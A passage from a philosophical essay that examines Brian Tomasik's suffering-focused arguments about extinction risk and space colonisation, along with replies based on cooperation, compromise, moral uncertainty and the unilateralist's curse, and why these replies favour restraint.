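In the early 2013 essay, Tomasik argued that someone who would press that button need not oppose efforts to prevent human extinction, because most catastrophes would leave survivors. People who have lived through a war or a collapse may be more frightened, tribal and aggressive, and if they or their descendants later colonised space, the result could be far crueller.

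He illustrated this with nuclear war. If a bad colonised future scores −1 and a good one +1, his probabilities give colonisation an expected value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. He then assumed:

- a 0.004 chance that nuclear winter permanently halts technological progress, which would prevent colonisation
- 40 survivable nuclear disasters for every permanent halt, giving them a total probability of 0.16
- a future that is 5% less barbaric if no nuclear disaster happens
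- a 0.2 chance of colonisation.

Preventing nuclear disaster makes colonisation more likely, which he counts as a cost, but it also makes colonisation less cruel if it happens:

(−0.4)(0.004) + (0.16 × 5%)(0.2) = −0.0016 + 0.0016 = 0

Tomasik admits he rigged the numbers to get a result of zero, though he finds them plausible. The 5% could represent, for example, a 5% chance that nuclear war makes the future twice as bad.

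The calculation seems to overstate the harm of preventing disasters. It counts every permanent halt that we prevent as leading to colonisation, even though it puts the chance of colonisation at only 0.2. Multiplying the harm by 0.2 as well reduces it to 0.00032, which is less than the benefit of prevention. But the result also depends heavily on the assumption of 40 survivable disasters for each permanent halt. With only four, the benefit falls to 0.00016, which is less than the harm with or without the correction.

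On 19 March 2013, Tomasik added a note saying that he was less convinced by the essay's argument and more worried that people working to reduce extinction risk might be causing astronomical amounts of suffering in expectation.

By November he had nevertheless developed a cautious case for preventing catastrophes in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* He argued that wars and other disasters could lead countries to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of tasks. Racing countries would take less care to avoid harming powerless minds, and he thought the resulting future might be 10% to 1,000% worse. He did not extend this argument to disaster shelters and other recovery measures, because they help humanity survive without preventing the chaos that makes people crueller.

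On 20 July 2015 he withdrew much of this support. He now thought that some catastrophes had a substantial chance of killing everyone, relative to their chance of causing only mayhem and conflict, so a number like the 40 in his nuclear example would be too high for them. He wrote that he no longer supported efforts to reduce extinction risks from anything other than AGI.

He makes an exception for AGI because he expects that most AGIs, if they killed everyone, would still colonise space in pursuit of their goals and spread suffering, as most human-controlled civilisations would. Even an AGI whose only goal was to make paperclips might experiment on sentient creatures or build sentient robots to run its factories. Protecting humanity from AGI therefore affects who colonises space more than whether anyone does, which removes Tomasik's main objection to this work. He still has only a weak reason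 to support it, because he only slightly prefers that humans do the colonising. In his list of beliefs, he gives a 52% probability that human-controlled AGI would result in less suffering, in expectation, than uncontrolled AGI.

Declining to support prevention is very different from causing a catastrophe. Tomasik writes that suffering reducers should never support catastrophes, even if they concluded that one would reduce suffering, because so many people care deeply about preventing them. In the 2013 version of the essay, he also thought they should probably oppose catastrophes when doing so took very few resources. Since 2015 he has recommended spending time and money on other projects, such as research on wild-animal suffering, but he does not suggest obstructing people who work on prevention.

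Utilitarianism doesn't treat killing as worse in itself than failing to save, so Tomasik needs practical reasons to rule out the first while accepting the second. He says he may also have a few moral rules that hold regardless of the consequences, but his examples are about promises and trusting relationships. On his view, then, a future in which humanity never colonises space is probably the better outcome, even if that is because humanity has died out. But his view still forbids causing a catastrophe to bring that future about, provided his practical reasons are good enough.

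### The case for reducing extinction risk

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that preventing extinction is good on most views that judge acts by their consequences. Their main reason is that future people will probably value some of what we value, or things we are neutral towards, and are very unlikely to value exactly what we think is bad. If future people are powerful enough to get what they want, they should create more good than bad.

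This reasoning is less reassuring to someone who gives suffering a very large weight, because people can cause suffering without wanting it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite factory farming, which exists because people like meat, not because they want animals to suffer.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also model a future in which today's world is extended into space. In their model, total welfare is positive if each animal's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight. Tomasik tends to use an even lower power, two-fifths, which further increases the weight of insects relative to humans. On that weighting, a future like the present might look bad even to a classical utilitarian. But Tomasik often changes his preferred power, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz warn that changing other assumptions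 could also reverse their result.

Both sides doubt one popular argument for survival, that future people will know more and can decide then whether to colonise space. Tomasik expects they would often choose badly. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think indifferent or malicious agents would control most of the bad futures and make worse decisions than we could now.

They admit that colonisation may look undesirable on strongly suffering-focused views, even if the future has a much better balance of good and bad than the present. But they think two considerations considerably strengthen the case for prevention. First, the same work often also prevents survivable disasters and promotes peace, which is close to the argument Tomasik came to doubt. Second, if humans don't colonise space, aliens or another species from Earth might, perhaps with worse results.

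Tomasik guesses there is about a 10% chance that another species on Earth would eventually colonise space in our place. For aliens, he supposes that colonisation guided by human values would score −0.5 and colonisation by aliens −1. If human values were sure to prevail, it would be better for us to go first whenever the chance of aliens coming later was above 50%. But he gives human values only a 50% chance of prevailing, and scores colonisation from Earth without them at −1 as well. Colonisation from Earth then has an expected value of (0.5 × −0.5) + (0.5 × −1) = −0.75, so the chance of aliens coming later would have to exceed 75% for it to be better that we go first. He finds it hard to be that confident, but says this possibility is a main reason he remains unsure whether colonisation would be bad.

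In an interview recorded on 3 December 2025 and introduced by Qureshi and Wiblin, Mogensen discussed arguments that the extinction of all sentient life could be morally desirable. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, observes that effective altruists who focus on the far future now pay more attention to AI risks other than extinction. She suggests that the reasons include faster AI progress, greater optimism about aligning AI with human goals, and worries about US governance. None of these reasons requires giving suffering extra weight, though the shift may bring these effective altruists' work closer to what Tomasik recommends.

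In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) approaches the question without relying on utilitarianism. He asks when it is acceptable to expose people to a risk they haven't agreed to. Driving a little too fast to get an injured person to hospital may be justified even if it slightly endangers pedestrians, but endangering them just to intensify somebody's pleasure is not. He thinks colonising space to create happy lives resembles the second case. The people who would suffer if the future went badly could not have consented, and they would mostly be different people from those who would be happy if it went well.

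Knutsson also says we should treat involuntary extinction roughly like any other involuntary mass death, so ten billion deaths are worse than ten million. This gives him a direct reason to oppose killing everyone, which the pure form lacks. He concludes that we should generally take only those measures against extinction that reduce, or at least don't increase, the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. His examples include certain AI safety mechanisms and avoiding great wars.

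This condition may be harder to meet than it sounds. Knutsson notes that keeping humanity alive also makes future generations' suffering possible, so a measure that only prevents extinction would probably not meet it. A measure that also makes wars less likely might, but only if a more peaceful future prevents more suffering than survival makes possible. Tomasik was trying to make the same comparison with his nuclear example.

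## Do cooperation and moral uncertainty answer the objection?

Tomasik holds that suffering reducers should never support catastrophes because so many other people care about preventing them. In the 2013 Center on Long-Term Risk essay on catastrophes, he argues that antagonizing so many people would be inefficient, and unwise by any sensible rule of thumb for getting along in society. Suffering reducers can instead choose projects that everyone can support, such as improving international cooperation so that countries don't race to build AGI. He also doubts that catastrophes would be the best focus even if nobody objected.

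These reasons don't require happiness to have any value, so someone who holds the pure form can accept them. It is less clear that they justify the word "never".

### Helping people whose values you reject

Tomasik sets out a more general rule in *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014). He recommends helping people with other values when a small sacrifice would help them a lot, and not harming what they care about when avoiding the harm means giving up only a small benefit. The rule applies more strongly the more powerful they are, and if they work against the person helping them, that person should stop until they cooperate again.

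In his example, fan clubs for two rival text editors, Emacs and Vi, will both have booths at a university fair. The Emacs club thinks Vi is harmful, so it counts each new Vi signup as half as bad as an Emacs signup is good. An hour helping to organise the fair brings each club 10 signups, which the Emacs club values at 10 − 5 = 5. An hour on its own booth brings it 15 signups and the Vi club none. By its own count, the booth is three times as good, and the Vi club has the same reasons to prefer its own booth.

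If both clubs help organise, each gets 20 signups and subtracts half of the other's 20, which leaves 10. The other results follow in the same way, with the Emacs club's score first:

| | Vi club helps organise | Vi club works on its booth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emacs club helps organise | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| Emacs club works on its booth | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

Whatever the Vi club does, the Emacs club scores 10 points more by working on its own booth. But if both clubs do this, each gets 7.5 instead of 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they call the selfish choice defecting.

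The clubs have more reason to cooperate if the fair will happen again next year. Tomasik doesn't calculate how much next year has to matter, but his numbers are enough to work it out. Suppose the Vi club copies whatever the Emacs club did last time. If the Emacs club defects once and then goes back to helping, it gains 20 − 10 = 10 this year and loses 10 − (−2.5) = 12.5 next year. Defecting therefore leaves it no better off if next year counts at least 10/12.5 = 0.8 times as much as this year. The threshold is the same if the Vi club responds by never helping again. How much next year counts depends on how likely another fair is and how much the club cares about it. A 90% chance of another fair, valued at 90% of this one, gives 0.81, which is barely enough.

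The threshold also depends on how much each club minds the other's signups. If neither minded them, a weight of 0.5 would be enough. If each thought the other's signups were exactly as bad as its own were good, cooperation would gain them nothing, because both would score 0 whether they all helped or all worked on their booths. This could be a problem for Tomasik, since someone who holds the pure form might see the success of space colonisation as overwhelmingly bad.

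### A bargain over space

Groups with opposed goals can still trade if they care about some parts of their disagreement more than others. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to build the first AGI. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while the animal welfarists would eliminate most habitats to end the suffering in them. The winner will control the future, and each side has a 50% chance. If winning is worth 100 and losing 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each side.

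But the ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of termites. The two sides could agree to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, choosing those the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of every species. If each side values this deal at 60% of a complete victory, each gets 60 for certain instead of 50 on average.

The terms of a compromise depend on each side's power. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, fighting would be worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. Using an illustrative formula for the possible compromises, Tomasik calculates that the bargain that maximises the product of the two sides' gains would give the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Both do better than by fighting, but the weaker side still gets far less. He says we may not like this, but he sees no way around it.

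Tomasik proposes a similar bargain over space. Suffering reducers would let others colonise it, and in return the colonisers would work harder to prevent the suffering this could cause, for example by not spreading wildlife and not running simulations that suffer. He expects that somebody will go on developing the technology anyway, so resistance gives suffering reducers only a tiny chance of getting everything they want, while a compromise gives them a better chance of getting part of it. In the meantime, both sides could move some of the money they donate to opposing causes to a project they both like. Ord had suggested the same thing in 2008 for charities on opposite sides of the gun control and abortion debates.

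But if suffering reducers have almost no chance of stopping colonisation, colonisers gain little from a promise not to try. The bargain is more promising if suffering reducers want something colonisers can easily provide. Tomasik points out that negative utilitarians don't need vast resources, because they aren't trying to fill the universe with anything. Most colonisers presumably dislike suffering too, and may agree to safeguards that need few resources even if they get nothing in return.

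The agreement would also be hard to enforce. Tomasik asks what would stop the colonisers of a distant galaxy from destroying the inspectors sent to check on them. He thinks the terms would be easiest to settle before the first probes leave, but the agreement would then last only if the colonisers' goals stayed the same for billions of years, which he thinks would be very hard to ensure. His proposal is more convincing as a reason for the two sides to work together now than as a contract about the distant future.

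### What moral uncertainty adds

Tomasik gives only a small role to the argument that he should want humanity to survive simply because he could be wrong about ethics. In the 2014 Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he writes that moral uncertainty provides "some additional oomph", but that the other reasons to cooperate are strong enough without it.

Tomasik denies that moral questions have right answers, but he can still be unsure what he would value if he heard more arguments or had more experience of life. With different genes and a different upbringing, he would have held other people's values, and he may yet come to hold them. He therefore treats what others believe as some evidence of what an idealised version of himself would believe.

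In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor examines the idea of idealised values, the ones you would hold if you were "perfectly wise and informed". He imagines finding them by spending as long as you like in a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent adviser. You could run experiments to learn, for instance, what you would have valued if you had come across the same thinkers in a different order. But repeating the reflection might lead you to different values, in which case there would be no single fact about what your idealised values are. Gloor also thinks people can reasonably differ in how far they defer to such reflection. Someone already firmly convinced that suffering comes first may not expect to learn much from those who disagree.

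*Why I Don't Account for Moral Uncertainty* takes a stricter position, comparing moral disagreement to disagreement about whether apples are tasty. On this view, giving any weight to the values you may hold in future is a matter of personal preference. The post still accepts good reasons to cooperate with people whose values differ, which supports Tomasik's claim that cooperation doesn't depend on moral uncertainty.

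Taking moral uncertainty seriously may not change someone's conclusion. At the hopeful end of Tomasik's range, the future scores −999,990 on his million-to-one weighting and +9 for a classical utilitarian. Someone who is 80% confident in the first view and 20% in the second gets 0.8 × (−999,990) + 0.2 × 9, or about −799,990. The classical view makes almost no difference because its numbers are so much smaller.

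One could instead give each view influence in proportion to how likely one thinks it is, so that no view dominates just because it involves larger numbers. This would strengthen the case for survival if most of the views a person finds plausible favour it. Tremlett (2025) similarly says in *Discussion Thread* that most moral frameworks, though not all, recommend reducing extinction risk. But moral uncertainty doesn't by itself determine which method to use, so Tomasik is right not to rely on it.

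### Acting in secret, or for the last time

Most of Tomasik's reasons for being nice apply only if other people can see what you do, as he acknowledges for reciprocity, gratitude, reputation and social norms. These reasons give little protection against someone who acts in secret, and none against someone who succeeds in killing everyone. A club that knows there will never be another fair gives next year a weight of 0, below the 0.8 it would need to keep cooperating. Tomasik also describes the race to control the first AGI as a prisoner's dilemma that happens only once, although many of the steps leading up to it are repeated.

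His rule, as he states it, also doesn't forbid the catastrophe his critics have in mind. Under it, people should avoid serious harm to others when this means giving up a *small* benefit. But if preventing colonisation would prevent an astronomical amount of suffering, the benefit is enormous by his standards.

Tomasik replies that it's too risky to cheat in secret. One slip could ruin your reputation, and your deception might show in ways you don't notice. He thinks it is better to become someone who really wants to help people with other values, whether or not they find out. He calls his rule a weak ethical injunction and recommends the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's work on why such injunctions can lead to better results than calculating the consequences of each act. He says the rule is weaker than the injunctions against lying and stealing because nobody can avoid upsetting some people.

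A weak injunction isn't enough to rule out catastrophes. Tomasik allows people to stop being nice to a group that keeps harming what they care about, and he would accept "temporary defection" if space colonisers showed no concern for suffering. He presumably doesn't mean that suffering reducers could then support a pandemic. If "never" is to hold without exception, the rule has to be at least as strict as the one against stealing.

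*Gains from Trade* contains part of a good argument for a rule that strict. In it, Tomasik mentions what Nick Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one member of a group can act alone and undo everyone else's restraint. Suppose 100 people could each cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly concluding that it would reduce suffering. If they all act on their own conclusions, the chance that at least one of them mistakenly causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. They would do better to agree that nobody will act alone. This reasoning holds even when someone could act secretly or the group will never interact again. Tomasik's own changes of mind about whether preventing catastrophes is good show how easily someone could get the answer wrong.

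A failed attempt could also greatly damage the cause. Tomasik worries that people will come to despise suffering reducers, and compares them with critics of technology, whom people sometimes smear by association with the Unabomber. Most people already care about preventing suffering, and he doesn't want the phrase "suffering reducer" to make them stop listening. He at first resisted the idea of cooperating with other value systems, and credits the researcher Carl Shulman with persuading him. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* likewise advises people with suffering-focused values to cooperate closely with those who work on extinction risk.

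Even for someone determined to prevent colonisation, a small chance of success may not be worth a ruined reputation, because the reputation matters on the same enormous scale. If the attempt failed and colonisation went ahead, the colonisers would have every reason to ignore the people who could have persuaded them to do it more humanely. This is Tomasik's strongest practical reply, because anyone who tries to kill everyone has to consider what happens if some people survive. The reply weakens as the chance of survivors falls, and by 2015 he thought that chance was lower for some catastrophes than he had assumed.

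### Cooperating with people who reason like you

The section that Caspar Oesterheld contributed to the 2014 essay describes a reason to cooperate even when there is no later round and no one is watching. Douglas Hofstadter called it superrationality. If two people make decisions in a sufficiently similar way, each can expect the other to make the same choice, so cooperating is a sign that the other will cooperate too.

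The Emacs example shows roughly how similar they would have to be. Suppose the clubs meet only once, and each assigns probability *p* to the other making the same choice. Helping to organise then has an expected score of 10*p* − 2.5(1 − *p*), while working on the booth has an expected score of 7.5*p* + 20(1 − *p*). Helping is better only if *p* is above 0.9.

Oesterheld doubts that most people are similar enough for this to work. If you save a stranger from drowning, other people's decisions about whether to save you probably have nothing to do with your thoughts on superrationality. He suggests that the wider multiverse may contain many agents who think about decision theory exactly as you do but have different values, and some of them may care about what happens on Earth. If you respect their values, they are more likely to respect yours where they live.

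Superrationality could give someone a reason not to destroy the world even if they were certain to succeed. But they would have to believe that such agents exist, that enough of them want life on Earth to continue, and that it makes sense to choose an act because of what it indicates about agents it can't affect. Decision theorists still disagree about the last point, so superrationality is too speculative to be the main protection against a catastrophe.

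### Is the restraint only strategic?

None of these replies makes an empty world a worse outcome on Tomasik's view. If someone could end all suffering with certainty, and no other agents would respond, Tomasik's reasons for cooperating would no longer apply. He acknowledges this in *Gains from Trade*, where he says compromise is important even if you don't care "in the slightest" about what the other side wants.

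Tomasik offers one reason that isn't strategic. Utilitarians care about other people's wellbeing or preferences, so if many people think something is wrong, that counts against it directly. But he admits this probably isn't enough, because animals and future generations vastly outnumber the people alive today.

The strategic reasons to compromise also get weaker as suffering reducers become more powerful. In Tomasik's bargains, each side makes concessions because the other might win. A dictator with no rivals would have little to gain from compromise, yet this is the person whose restraint would matter most. The same is true of a classical utilitarian dictator who could replace everyone with happier beings, so the problem is a reason to worry about any utilitarian with that much power, not a reason to prefer classical utilitarianism.

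Tomasik's advice to become someone who wants to help answers this worry better. He describes emotions as a way of making credible commitments, since people often stay loyal even when they have nothing more to gain. Someone who had developed such loyalty might refuse to end the world even if they could do it safely. That would make them more trustworthy without changing what their theory implies. But other people would find it hard to tell whether the loyalty was real, and someone who still believed the theory might try to overcome that loyalty.

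Another objection is that Tomasik bases his restraint on moral views he doesn't share. He appeals to common sense, the Golden Rule and what children learn in kindergarten. But most people who follow these rules think life is worth living. Someone who thinks happiness has no value could interpret "do no harm" as allowing painless killing, since in their view the victim loses nothing of value and avoids future suffering. They could also say they are treating others as they would want to be treated.

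Tomasik can answer that he is using common morality as evidence of what works. He asks why the Golden Rule would be so widespread if following it were a bad policy. This is a reasonable argument for keeping promises and returning favours, which people have long done. It is much weaker when applied to extinction, because nobody has experience of that, and because rules that help people who want to live won't necessarily help someone who would prefer an empty world.

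In March 2025, users of the EA Forum argued about this in Tremlett's thread, which accompanied a debate on whether to prioritise preventing extinction or improving the futures in which we survive. On 17 March, John Salter wrote that the far future seemed bad on average on our current trajectory, so reducing extinction risk would only multiply the harm. Two days later, Greg Colbourn asked why someone with this view wouldn't work to *increase* extinction risk. He thought it would be odd for doing nothing to be the best option when so much was at stake. Salter replied that this would be hard to do without breaking good heuristics such as not lying and not killing people.

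Salter's answer is close to Tomasik's appeal to ethical injunctions, and it also leaves open why someone with his view of the future should follow them. On 20 March, a user called MichaelStJules suggested an option between sabotage and doing nothing. People with this view could argue publicly that reducing extinction risk is harmful or highly uncertain in value, and persuade others not to work on it, without breaking any norms.

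Tomasik's account of compromise seems to allow this kind of persuasion. He thinks open argument often benefits everyone, because many people want to hear good reasons to change their minds, whereas acting on a disputed question is more likely to help one side at the other's expense. But if the persuasion worked, extinction would become more likely, which is what Colbourn asked about. Unlike with sabotage, people who want humanity to survive could hear the argument and answer it.
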